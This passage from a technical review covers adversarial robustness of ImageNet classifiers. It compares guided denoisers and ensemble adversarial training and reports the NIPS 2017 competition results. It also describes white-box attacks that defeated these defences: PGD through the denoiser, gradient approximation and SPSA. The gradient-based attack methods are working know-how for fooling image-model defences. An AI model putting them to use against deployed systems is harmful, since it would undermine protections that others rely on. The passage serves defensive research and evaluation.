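| HGD and ensemble-trained Inception v3 | 76.9% | 72.5% | 72.1% |

The denoiser raised the ensemble-trained network's black-box accuracy by about 10 points. The two systems with a denoiser were 72.1% and 72.2% accurate, so adding ensemble adversarial training did not improve on HGD alone.

No attack in this table takes the denoiser into account, so the results don't establish that adversarial training is unnecessary with a good denoiser. With Xie and colleagues' random layers, too, adversarial training made little difference under the Carlini–Wagner attack until the attacker took the layers into account.

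The 61.7% in the middle row also shows that these attacks are mild. The attacker had the weights of the ensemble-trained network, which has no denoiser for the attack to miss. Yet Guo and colleagues had reduced an ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 to 5.1% with white-box I-FGSM at roughly half the perturbation size. Averaging in the FGSM result, taking only four steps, and dividing the attack among several models all raise the 61.7% figure. A defence that does well on this test set may still fail against a more thorough multi-step attack.

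Liao and colleagues got better results by combining two classifiers, each with its own denoiser. When they averaged the logits of an ordinary Inception v3 and an ensemble-trained one, clean accuracy was 78.6% and black-box accuracy at ε = 16 was 75.7%. Their competition entry used the same principle with four classifiers.

### Less training data

HGD needed far less training than ensemble adversarial training. It was trained on 210,000 adversarial images, made from 30,000 photographs, for at most 30 passes, or 6.3 million training examples. Tramèr and colleagues trained Inception v3 on all 1.2 million ImageNet photographs for about 280 passes, or roughly 336 million examples. Liao and colleagues concluded that learning denoising alone is much easier than learning denoising and classification together.

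These numbers exclude the training of the classifier that HGD relies on, which was trained on all 1.2 million photographs. The saving holds for people who already have a trained classifier, as most people working with ImageNet do. Someone starting from nothing would have to train the classifier before the denoiser.

### Other classifiers and unseen classes

A denoiser trained for one classifier can protect another. Liao and colleagues put the denoiser guided by Inception v3 in front of a ResNet and compared it with one guided by the ResNet itself.

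| In front of the ResNet | Clean | Black-box, ε = 4 | Black-box, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.5% | 67.8% | 48.6% |
| HGD guided by Inception v3 | 77.4% | 76.1% | 72.7% |
| HGD guided by the ResNet | 78.4% | 76.5% | 74.6% |

The borrowed denoiser provided more than 90% of the improvement at ε = 16 and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. One denoiser could therefore protect several classifiers, including some whose owners don't want to train a denoiser themselves. Salman and colleagues later found a similar result with random noise. On ImageNet, at a Euclidean distance of 0.5, their provable accuracy was 33% with a denoiser trained using the protected classifier, 31% with one trained using other classifiers, and 4% without a denoiser.

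Liao and colleagues also tested whether HGD works on kinds of object missing from its training images. They trained a logit-guided denoiser on photographs from 750 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250. Black-box accuracy at ε = 16 was 41.7% without a defence and 72.2% with the denoiser, the same as in the main experiment with all classes. Under the "white-box" attacks at ε = 16, accuracy with the denoiser was 65.7%, below the 69.2% in the main experiment, though the test photographs were different.

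This is good evidence that the denoiser doesn't just memorise what each class looks like. However, the classes were not entirely new to the system, because Inception v3 was trained on all 1,000 of them and the logit loss compares all 1,000 scores for every training image. Guiding the denoiser with a classifier that wasn't trained on the 250 classes would be a harder test, but that classifier couldn't classify images from them.

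### A denoiser that adds noise

Liao and colleagues found that HGD's output contains more pixel noise than the adversarial image it started from, yet the classifier usually labels it correctly. The classifier still mislabels the pixel-guided denoiser's output, even though that denoiser reduces the noise.

Liao and colleagues plotted HGD's estimate against the true perturbation, as they had for the pixel-guided denoiser. The two were strongly correlated, so HGD detects the attacker's pattern and subtracts it. But the slope was greater than 1, so it subtracts too much on average, and the individual estimates scattered widely around the line. They concluded that HGD removes the adversarial perturbation and also adds a perturbation of its own that helps the classifier. They suggested the name "anti-adversarial transformer".

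The linear model helps explain this. If a denoiser subtracts 1.2 times the perturbation, the score rises past its clean value of 8 to about 11.4, and the classifier is more confident than it was on the clean image. Random scatter around the line hardly changes the score, even if the scatter is large. The HGD loss would discourage such overconfidence because it compares the classifier's response with its response to the clean image, but it has no term that discourages pixel noise.

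HGD's added pattern seems to suit some classifiers better than others. Liao and colleagues used one denoiser guided by the ordinary Inception v3 and another guided by the ensemble-trained one. When each classifier received only the output of its own denoiser, the averaged system was 73.4% accurate under the "white-box" attacks at ε = 16. When both classifiers received both outputs, accuracy fell to 67.8%. The ResNet result shows that much of the benefit carries over to another classifier, but apparently not all of it.

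Modern denoisers can also move an image further from the original. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, studied purification with diffusion models, which add random noise to an image and then remove it step by step. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, purification increased the average Euclidean distance to the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64. The images also became less similar to the originals by a measure designed to reflect human perception. The cause differs from HGD's, since most of the variation in a diffusion model's output comes from its own random numbers, whereas HGD contains no randomness and learned its changes from a classifier. Still, both kinds of denoiser can improve accuracy without bringing the image closer to the original.

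HGD's useful noise can push Inception v3 towards the right answer because the classifier is still as sensitive to small patterns as it was before. This sensitivity is also a weakness, because an attacker who knows the denoiser can look for an input whose denoised version contains a harmful pattern. HGD's own training already sends gradients back through the classifier and the denoiser. In 2018 Athalye and Carlini extended this backpropagation to the input image and used ordinary PGD to reduce the defended classifier's accuracy to 0% at ε = 4.

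## Both defences in the NIPS 2017 competition

A few months before Athalye and Carlini defeated HGD, it won a competition that also included ensemble adversarial training. Google Brain organised the competition for NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. Teams submitted attacks and defences, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. Most earlier robustness figures came from researchers testing their own defences. The organisers, Kurakin and colleagues, considered the competition less conclusive than a mathematical proof but much closer to real security conditions than a test by a defence's own designers.

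### Rules and scoring

The competition had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams submitted programs. Each attack program received batches of 100 images with a perturbation budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255, and had 500 seconds to change each batch. The organisers clipped any change that exceeded the budget, then passed the images to the defence programs, which had to classify each one. The attackers could not query the defences, so they were all nominally black-box attackers.

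The competition had three optional development rounds, on 1 August, 1 September and 15 September. The final round, with a deadline of 1 October, had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The development rounds used 1,000 images available to all participants, and the final used 5,000 secret images. The organisers collected new photographs that fit ImageNet's classes, labelled them with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand.

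Tramèr and colleagues say the competition's photographs were deliberately easy to classify. Their ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 was 97.9% accurate on the clean test images, compared with 79.8% on ImageNet's validation set. Competition scores therefore look much better than the ImageNet figures from other tests.

A defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks:

score(d) = (1 / (|A| · N)) · Σ over a in A, Σ over k of [ d(a(xₖ)) = yₖ ]

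A is the set of attacks, N is the number of images, and the bracket is 1 if the defence classifies the attacked image correctly and 0 otherwise. Targeted attacks counted as much as untargeted ones, although they were much weaker. The organisers left out attacks that did not process all the images. The published totals imply that 145 of the 156 attacks remained, so a defence that got every image wrong under one attack lost at most 1/145 of the total, or 0.7 percentage points.

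### From first place to 56th

The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 was one of the organisers' baselines. In the August round it finished first of 70 defences with a score of 95.3%, ahead of the runner-up's 89.9%. Nobody outside the group had the network's weights at that point, so competitors had to compute their attacks on other models, which is the kind of attack ensemble adversarial training is designed to resist.

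Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, in a file dated 18 August. In the final it scored 77.3% and ranked 56th of 107.

Attackers still could not send queries, but they could now run the released network inside their own attack program and follow its gradients. The baseline in the final had the same weights, so a perturbation that fooled the attacker's copy also fooled the baseline. Using the released network as a source model was therefore a white-box attack on the baseline.

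Many teams used ensemble-trained networks to build their attacks. The winning untargeted attack, which adds momentum to I-FGSM, used eight source models, including all three ensemble-trained networks. The fourth-placed team trained a neural network to produce perturbations and gave it the gradients of the released Inception ResNet v2 as an extra input, because that model was the strongest public defence. At the smallest perturbation limit, the winning targeted attack gave Inception ResNet v2 two thirds of the total weight and the rest to an ordinary Inception v3.

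According to *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018), a report on a follow-up competition, the winners had chosen their source models mainly by guessing what defenders would use. The network's good result in August therefore made it a more attractive target. The winning targeted attack produced its chosen wrong class 40.2% of the time across all defences, even though its designers had not seen targeted attacks transfer between models. Presumably most of its successes were against defences that used the public networks.

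Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who finished fourth in the defence track, ran an experiment that shows how much the choice of source models mattered. He computed a modified Carlini–Wagner attack at a budget of 16 on different sets of models and tried the results on the released Inception ResNet v2, with and without a 2×2 median filter in front. Converted from the misclassification rates that Kurakin and colleagues give in the competition report, the accuracies were:

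| Source models | Released network | Median filter and released network |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary Inception v3 | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| Seven ordinary networks | 76.3% | 69.4% |
| Four adversarially trained networks, including the target | 5.6% | 69.4% |
| Nine networks of both kinds, including the target | 5.0% | 60.6% |

An attacker without the weights could reduce accuracy to 76.3% by using seven other networks, while one with the weights could reduce it to about 5%. All the percentages are multiples of 1/160, so Berdibekov apparently used only 160 images, but the gap between the two accuracies is far too large to be due to chance.

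The release doesn't explain the whole fall from 95.3% to 77.3%. The two rounds used different images, and the attacks had improved from round to round. Sangxia Huang, whose untargeted attack finished second, tested it at 16/255 on photographs that an ordinary Inception v3 classified correctly. Against it, the released Inception ResNet v2, one of his source models, was 12.6% accurate. Two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks that he had held out were 37.2% and 41.9% accurate, down from about 66% under the worst of Tramèr and colleagues' 20 transfer attacks. Some of this drop may be due to the release, because one of Huang's source models had been trained with the same method as the held-out networks.

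### Public networks behind private preprocessing

Defenders could use the released network too. Few teams had the resources for adversarial training on ImageNet, so most started from the released network and added something of their own. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, his slides for a workshop at the conference, Goodfellow (2017) reported that all top ten defences in the third development round used ensemble adversarial training at least in part. Most of the top entries in the final also built on the released network.

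Berdibekov's table may explain why this worked. The median filter slightly lowered accuracy when the attack came from ordinary networks, but raised it from 5.6% to 69.4% when the attacker had used the released network. The attacker had computed the gradients without the filter, so the attack was white-box against the network alone but oblivious to the filter.

The filter did not work well without an adversarially trained network, however. An ordinary Inception v3 was 0% accurate under an attack computed on its own weights, with or without the filter. Berdibekov's entry, which applied the filter and then averaged the predictions of several adversarially trained networks, scored 91.2%.

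Xie and colleagues finished second with 92.4%. They put random resizing (to between 310 and 330 pixels) and random padding in front of the released Inception ResNet v2. They also flipped the image half the time and averaged the network's predictions over 30 random versions. The baseline used the same classifier, so these additions account for the whole 15.1-point difference between the two scores, which makes this the cleanest comparison among the leading entries. But Xie and colleagues say in the competition report that attackers did not know about the random layers, so the 15.1 points measure the benefit against attackers who had the network's weights and ignored the preprocessing.

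The winning entry came from Liao and colleagues, who scored 95.3% in the final. (The ensemble-trained network's score in August happens to be the same.) Their system had four classifiers:

- an ensemble-trained Inception v3
- an ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2
- a 152-layer ResNet
- a ResNeXt-101, a later relative of the ResNets

Each classifier had its own feature-guided HGD, and the system averaged the logits of all four.

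The difference between 95.3% and 77.3% does not show that denoising is a better defence than ensemble adversarial training, because two of the winning system's four classifiers were ensemble-trained and the system differs from the baseline in several other ways. Averaging several classifiers helps by itself. None of the three untargeted attacks that the competition report describes in detail used a 152-layer ResNet or a ResNeXt-101 as a source, so half of the system consisted of networks that those attacks were not crafted on. The published results do not include the score of the same four classifiers without the denoisers, which would isolate the denoisers' contribution, or the score of a version with four ordinary classifiers, which would show whether ensemble adversarial training was still necessary.

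Liao and colleagues also prepared their denoisers well for this competition. They trained them on 14 kinds of attack, all at a budget of 16. Most of these were multi-step attacks on several models together, as were most of the leading attacks in the competition. The team probably had a good idea of what to expect, since the same six people won both attack tracks.

Their system was also faster than the other leading entries. It took a median of 51 seconds per 100 images, while Xie and colleagues' 30 random versions took 126 seconds. The released network alone took 17 seconds.

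*Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), a paper announcing another competition, says the 2017 results demonstrated that ensemble adversarial training is effective against transfer attacks. The August round supports this, at least for the attacks of that time. The final is poor evidence either way, because the released network no longer faced only transfer attacks and most of the successful entries combined that network with something else.

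### Average and worst-case accuracy

After the competition, the organisers also computed each defence's accuracy under the single attack that harmed it most:

worst(d) = min over a in A of (1/N) · Σ over k of [ d(a(xₖ)) = yₖ ]

This figure did not affect the ranking. The table gives it for the top five defences, the released network, and the entry with the highest worst-case accuracy.

| Rank | Team or entry | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
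|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Liao and colleagues | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Xie and colleagues | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | Yerkebulan Berdibekov | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Released Inception ResNet v2 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

If worst-case accuracy decided the ranking, the top four defences would finish in reverse order, all far behind Rafael Moraes's entry. His defence randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the released network. Its accuracy was at least 53.6% under every submitted attack, including those that used the released network as a source, and its median running time was the same as the network's alone.

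A made-up example with two defences and five attacks shows how the two measures can disagree.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Attack 5 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 98% | 98% | 97% | 97% | 20% | 82% | 20% |
| Defence B | 82% | 80% | 78% | 75% | 60% | 75% | 60% |

Defence A has the higher average because it does very well against four of the attacks, but defence B does better in the worst case because it has no weakness comparable to A's. If five more teams enter copies of attack 1, A's average rises to 90% and B's to only 78.5%, although neither defence has become more secure. The average therefore depends on which attacks are entered, and many weak attacks can hide one that works. In the competition, targeted attacks made up 65 of the 156 submissions.

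The winner's real results look much like those of defence A. Liao and colleagues' system misclassified 33,956 of 725,000 adversarial images. A single attack caused 4,408 of these errors, or 13%, and succeeded on almost nine in ten of its images. These totals mean that at most 12 of the 145 attacks fooled the system on more than half of their images, so most attackers would have had little success against it.

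Which measure matters more depends on what the attacker can find out. An attacker who knows nothing about the defence and gets only one attempt can't tell which of 145 attacks to use, so the average is a reasonable estimate in that case. The best untargeted attack fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average but only 13.6% of the time against the defence that resisted it best, and no attack fooled every defence on more than 34.1% of the images. An attacker who can try several attacks and see the results will soon find the one that works. The rules in AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* allowed attackers up to 1,000 queries per image. They also required every defence to give deterministic answers, which would have excluded Xie and colleagues' random layers in their 2017 form.

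The worst case covers only the attacks that teams happened to submit, so even Moraes's 53.6% is an upper bound.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that the defences incorporating ensemble adversarial training did better in the worst case, and give Moraes's entry as the best example. But the winning system also contained two ensemble-trained networks and fell to 11.8%, and the released network alone fell to 1.9%, so the training alone can't have protected Moraes's entry. The random perturbation raised the figure from 1.9% to 53.6%, perhaps because ensemble adversarial training had made the network robust to whatever was left of the attack, as it seems to have done with Berdibekov's filter.

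Competitors had to publish their code, so attackers in the 2018 follow-up competition could study the best defences of 2017. Sharma and colleagues, who won both attack tracks in 2018, tested three of those defences on the 1,000 public images. The 2018 competition allowed perturbations of up to 32/255, twice the 2017 maximum.

| Defence | Clean | 2017's winning attack, with 7 steps | Attack by a trained network |
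|---|---|---|---|
| Released Inception ResNet v2 | 96.5% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Xie and colleagues' entry | 97.1% | 28.5% | 0.1% |
| Liao and colleagues' entry | 98.3% | 30.1% | 0.0% |

The attack in the last column uses the same approach as the fourth-placed untargeted attack of 2017 but doubles the perturbation. Both attacks included the released ensemble-trained networks among their source models, so they were partly white-box attacks on the classifiers inside all three defences. Neither used the gradient of Liao and colleagues' denoisers or accounted for Xie and colleagues' random layers.

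## White-box tests of both defences (2018 to 2019)

None of the competition's attacks used the gradients of the winning system's denoisers. In 2018, two groups of researchers attacked HGD using its gradients, and both measured an accuracy of 0%. In other tests from the same period, attackers had full knowledge of the fixed and random transformations, and of ensemble adversarial training.

### The gradient through a denoiser

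A learned denoiser D and the classifier f behind it form one longer neural network, f(D(x)), and the chain rule gives its gradient:

∇ₓ L(f(D(x)), y) = J_D(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), with z = D(x)

The last factor is the classifier's gradient at the denoised image. J_D(x), the denoiser's Jacobian, is a table showing how much each pixel value of the output changes when each pixel value of the input changes. For an Inception v3 image it has 268,203² entries, or about 72 billion, but backpropagation avoids building the full table by passing the gradient back through the denoiser one layer at a time, as in any other network.

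A small example shows what an attacker gains from this. Suppose a linear classifier gives two neighbouring pixel values the weights 3 and −1, and the denoiser replaces both values with their average. An oblivious attacker looks only at the weights, so they lower the first value by ε and raise the second by ε. This would lower the undefended score by 4ε, but the average stays the same and the denoiser removes the attack completely. A white-box attacker works out the score of the whole system:

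3 · (x₁ + x₂)/2 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + x₂

They lower both values by ε, and the score falls by 2ε. The denoiser has halved the damage from the best attack, but in the oblivious test it appeared to prevent all damage. On an image with hundreds of thousands of pixel values, half the damage can easily be enough to change the answer.

In February 2018, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues attacked HGD at a perturbation budget of only 2/255 in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. HGD was 75% accurate when they computed the attack on the undefended classifier but 0% accurate when they ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier together.

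In April, Athalye and Carlini got the same result at 4/255, using the code and weights that Liao and colleagues had published. They also ran a targeted attack with a random wrong class for each image, and the system predicted that class every time. They used unmodified PGD. HGD is deterministic and every step has a gradient, so nothing in it hinders the attack.

Uesato and colleagues define a system's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between its measured loss under that attack and its true worst-case loss. Measured in accuracy, HGD's obscurity to the oblivious attack is at least 75 percentage points. They suggest that readers of a robustness figure should ask whether the test would have found adversarial examples if there were any. An attack computed on the classifier alone may miss them even if the full system is easy to fool.

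### Transformations without a usable gradient

Many input transformations have steps without a usable gradient, and some also make random choices. Pixel Deflection, which Prakash and colleagues introduced in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018), has both properties. It replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones, mostly outside the regions that matter for recognising the object, and then smooths the result with a wavelet denoiser.

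In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe general methods for testing such defences. If a transformation g has no usable gradient, the attacker can approximate one. A transformation meant to clean an image should return nearly the same image, so g(x) ≈ x, and its slope should be close to 1 on average. This gives

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), with z = g(x)

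The attacker runs the image through the real transformation, computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed image, and applies it to the original pixels as if the transformation had changed nothing. For example, a filter that rounds pixel values to 0 or 1 turns 0.45 into 0. The filter's slope there is zero, so the exact gradient doesn't show the attacker which way to change the pixel. If the attacker assumes a slope of 1 instead, they can keep raising the value in small steps until it passes 0.5 and the filter rounds it to 1.

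An oblivious attacker also ignores g, but computes every gradient at the untransformed image, so the attack never accounts for the transformation's effect. With the approximation, each step starts from the transformation's actual output, and later steps can correct earlier errors. Each step is less accurate, so the attack often needs more steps. If the transformation is not close to the identity, the attacker can replace it with another smooth function, but only in the backward pass. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that replacing it in the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or useless.

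For a random transformation t, the attacker averages over the randomness:

∇ₓ E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y) ]

In practice, the attacker draws a few random versions of the image at each step and follows their average gradient. Xie and colleagues had attacked their own random resizing and padding with 21 fixed patterns, and the perturbations fitted those patterns too closely. Drawing new patterns at every step avoids this without going through all 12,528 possible patterns.

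Uesato and colleagues also used an attack that needs no gradient at all, called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). It moves every pixel value up or down at random by a small amount h, then moves them all the opposite way, and compares the losses:

ĝ = v · (L(x + h·v) − L(x − h·v)) / (2h)

Here v consists of random +1s and −1s, and the attack averages ĝ over many choices of v. Each estimate is very noisy but takes only two evaluations, regardless of the number of pixels. SPSA needs only the system's output scores, so an attacker without the weights could also use it, given enough queries.

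The next table compares ImageNet accuracy under weaker attacks, which accounted for only part of the defence or none of it, with accuracy under attacks designed for the defence. The results at 2/255 come from Uesato and colleagues, those at 4/255 from Athalye and Carlini (who give no figures for weaker attacks), and the other two from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

| Defence | Perturbation | Weaker attack | Adaptive white-box attack |
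|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| HGD | 4/255 | – | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2/255 | 36% | about 1% |
| Random resizing and padding | 8/256 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Strongest transformation of Guo and colleagues | Euclidean ratio 0.01 | over 60% | 0% |
| Pixel Deflection | 4/255 | – | 0% |

The defences failed at a sixth of the perturbation size that Guo and colleagues had used for most of their reported results, a Euclidean ratio of 0.06. Attacking cropping required averaging, attacking JPEG compression and rounding required the approximate gradient, and attacking total-variance minimisation and quilting required both. Guo and colleagues told the critics that the defence might be stronger against an attacker who didn't know the exact quilting process.

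The attacks on the randomised defences succeeded too consistently for chance to explain. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner counted an attack on random resizing and padding as successful only if the system was wrong ten times out of ten, and they still made it output their chosen class for every image. For Pixel Deflection, Athalye and Carlini required the chosen class nine times out of ten and succeeded on 97% of images.

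*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examines nine defences from one 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on a design that made gradients useless to an attacker. The paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

One of the seven, PixelDefend, is an early form of purification that uses a generative model to move an image towards the kind of images the model was trained on. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/256, an ordinary classifier protected by PixelDefend was 9% accurate under attack. PixelDefend did not make a classifier trained on PGD examples any more robust.

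### Ensemble adversarial training under multi-step attacks

Ensemble adversarial training appeared at the same conference, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner left it out because Tramèr and colleagues claimed only black-box security for it. Tramèr's group had already conceded, without giving figures, that it did not withstand white-box multi-step attacks.

In March 2018, Kannan and colleagues reported accuracy under the most damaging of eight single-step and multi-step attacks, with budgets of up to 16/255 and at most ten steps. All the attacks were targeted, which is harder for the attacker, because untargeted attacks on ImageNet can succeed by making the network confuse two similar breeds of dog.

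| Training | White-box accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7% |
| Single-step adversarial | 1.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 1.3% |
| PGD examples and clean images | 3.9% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 27.9% |

The ensemble-trained network had an accuracy of 1.3%, hardly better than an undefended network and no better than one trained on its own single-step examples. The figures for ordinary and single-step training match those Kurakin and colleagues published in 2016 for a 20-step attack, so they may come from that paper. The result for ensemble training is consistent with the 5.1% that Guo and colleagues measured at roughly half the perturbation size.

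Liao and colleagues had claimed that HGD made a classifier more robust than ensemble adversarial training against both white-box and black-box attacks. The white-box part of that claim does not hold when the attacker knows the whole system. The two defences are hard to rank because HGD failed at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, while Kannan and colleagues reported only the worst result for ensemble adversarial training across budgets up to 16/255. Both defences had accuracy close to zero, though, and only Liao and colleagues had claimed a white-box advantage.

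### Adversarial logit pairing

The 27.9% in the last row was a striking improvement, and it did not last long. Adversarial logit pairing adds a term to adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's response to a clean image xᵢ and its response to the adversarial version x′ᵢ:

J + λ · (1/m) · Σᵢ ‖z(xᵢ) − z(x′ᵢ)‖²

J is the usual loss on clean and adversarial images, z gives the logits, m is the number of pairs and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In ordinary adversarial training, the network learns to label both images in a pair correctly, for example as a cat. The penalty also trains it to treat them as versions of the same photograph. Kannan and colleagues trained an Inception v3 on 53 machines for about six days, and accuracy on clean images fell to 72%.

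In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (July 2018), Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye tested a ResNet that Kannan and colleagues had released. They first increased the number of PGD steps in the published test code from 20 to 100, which lowered accuracy considerably. With their own PGD attack, run for up to 1,000 steps, accuracy at 16/255 fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

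Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that logit pairing sometimes made it bumpier and lower close to the image. The attack therefore needed more steps, but it still succeeded. They also pointed out that the method departs from Mądry and colleagues' min-max problem because it trains partly on clean images and generates adversarial examples by targeting a particular wrong class instead of maximising the loss for the correct one.

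Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result privately, but said their published figures came from other, unreleased models that they were still investigating. So the 0.6% does not directly refute the 27.9%. But they had stopped their attacks at ten steps, and a model trained by the same method lost nearly all its accuracy when the attack ran longer, so the 27.9% is best read as a loose upper bound.

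*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) describes similar failures in related methods. Clean logit pairing trains a model to respond similarly to randomly paired clean images. A stronger PGD attack lowered its accuracy from 62.4% to 4.1%. In one test, however, adversarial logit pairing had 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, 1.7 points more than adversarial training alone, so it may help a little in easier settings.

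### Does a white-box failure matter?

The papers that introduced the two defences had both argued that black-box attacks were the practical case. Tramèr and colleagues added that an attacker may not be able to send queries to a classifier that is part of a larger system, such as a self-driving car.

Athalye and Carlini replied that this does not justify oblivious tests. An attacker without the weights may still know that a denoiser is in place and what kind it is, lacking only its exact parameters. They also pointed out that many earlier defences already withstood oblivious attacks, so one more success adds little evidence of robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* goes further, arguing that the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to send queries. It also rejects limits on the attacker's computing time, since making an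 attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

Tramèr and colleagues agree with much of this, since their black-box attacker knows which defence is in place. The critics' objection to oblivious tests therefore applies mainly to HGD. It applies to the experiments on ensemble adversarial training only where they used undefended source models.

Both groups published their weights, so anyone who protects a system with the downloaded HGD or ensemble-trained network gives attackers white-box access to that network. Training a private version avoids this.

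But Athalye and Carlini say that, in their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box attacks too. Kannan and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Their transfer attack, which used a network trained with logit pairing as its source model, lowered the accuracy of the ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%, a serious loss but still far above 1.3%. Uesato and colleagues reduced HGD's accuracy to 0%, but they still credit both HGD and ensemble adversarial training with real progress against black-box attacks.

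### Training on multi-step attacks

By 2019, according to Carlini and colleagues, few defences had withstood adaptive attacks. The most prominent exception was adversarial training with PGD, as Mądry and colleagues described it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner measured 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/256, and could not disprove the original claims.

PGD training could still have left a network vulnerable and only made its gradients misleading, as training on single-step attacks does. Uesato and colleagues checked for this with SPSA, an attack that does not use the network's gradient. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network was 47% accurate under a gradient-based attack and 51% under SPSA. Only 0.2% of images had an adversarial example that SPSA found and PGD missed. If the gradients had been misleading, SPSA should have found many more adversarial examples.

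It also matters which network the multi-step examples come from. Cascade adversarial training computes them on a network trained earlier, adds them to the training data, and uses only single-step attacks on the network in training. This resembles ensemble adversarial training with stronger examples from the fixed model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that on CIFAR-10, cascade training gave about 15% accuracy under white-box attack at a budget of 0.015, compared with over 70% for PGD training. Fixed examples do not adapt to the network's remaining weaknesses, even when a multi-step attack produced them.

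In December 2018, Xie, Wu and colleagues reported in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* much better results from PGD training on ImageNet than the discouraging 3.9% that Kannan and colleagues had got. They trained only on adversarial images, with 30 attack steps per image at a budget of 16/256. This required about 30 times as much computation as ordinary training, and a 152-layer ResNet needed 52 hours on 128 GPUs.

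They also put denoising inside the network. Each denoising block takes the feature map from one stage of the ResNet and replaces the value at every position i with a weighted average over all positions j:

yᵢ = (1/C(x)) · Σⱼ w(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

The weight w is larger when the features at the two positions are similar, and C(x) normalises the sum. The block then passes the result through a small convolution and adds the output to the original features, so that the network can keep useful detail. Unlike HGD, the denoising blocks are trained together with the classifier, on attacks that pass through the blocks.

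The next table separates the effect of training from that of denoising. The attacks are white-box PGD at 16/256 with a random target class, and the attacker's gradient passes through the denoising blocks.

| Network | Clean | 10 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, adversarial logit pairing | 72% | 27.9% | – |
| ResNet-152, PGD training | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152, PGD training and four denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

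The abstract compares 55.7% with the earlier 27.9%, a gain of 27.8 points. Denoising accounts for only 3.2 of those points, and the other 24.6 come from PGD training and the larger network. A smaller ResNet with 101 layers and no denoising blocks reached 49.7%, so the training method probably mattered most. Xie and colleagues describe the comparison with logit pairing as one between whole systems.

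The gain from denoising is small but fairly well supported, and was still 3.4 points after 2,000 attack steps. Adding four ordinary blocks, or four blocks without the averaging, helped less than any kind of denoising the team tried, including a simple 3×3 mean filter. It is less clear that the denoising blocks work by removing adversarial noise. They also raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy by 3 points, almost as much as its accuracy under attack, but made no clear difference to the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network. They may instead make a network easier to train on adversarial images.

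Running the attack for 2,000 steps instead of ten still lowered both networks' accuracy by about 13 percentage points, so the headline figure of 55.7% overstated robustness. But accuracy fell little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, whereas more steps had reduced the logit-pairing model's accuracy almost to zero. Later work has surpassed these figures, which apply only to targeted attacks. Accuracy would be lower under an untargeted attack.

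PGD training also greatly reduced clean accuracy. The ResNet-152 was 78.9% accurate after ordinary training and 62.3% after PGD training, a loss of more than 16 points. Inception v3 had lost about 2 points with ensemble adversarial training and half a point with HGD. These small losses had been part of the appeal of both defences, but neither was robust to an attacker who knew the whole system.

PGD training helped even when the attacker lacked the network's weights. Xie and colleagues took the five best attacks of the 2017 competition, doubled the maximum budget to 32, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. The winning system of 2017, with its four HGDs, was 0.04% accurate. The PGD-trained ResNet-152 was 43.1% accurate, and 46.4% with four denoising blocks. The older system was at a disadvantage because the attacks' source models included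 public ensemble-trained networks, but even without the two most effective attacks it was only 13.4% accurate. An entry based on feature denoising won the defence track of the 2018 competition with 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attacks, about ten points ahead of the runner-up.

### Single-step training with a random start

The cost of PGD training led researchers back to single-step attacks. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong and co-authors reported that FGSM training could match PGD training if each attack started from a random point. The attack first draws a random perturbation η within the budget, then takes one gradient step and returns any excess to the limit:

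δ = Clip(η + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + η), y)))

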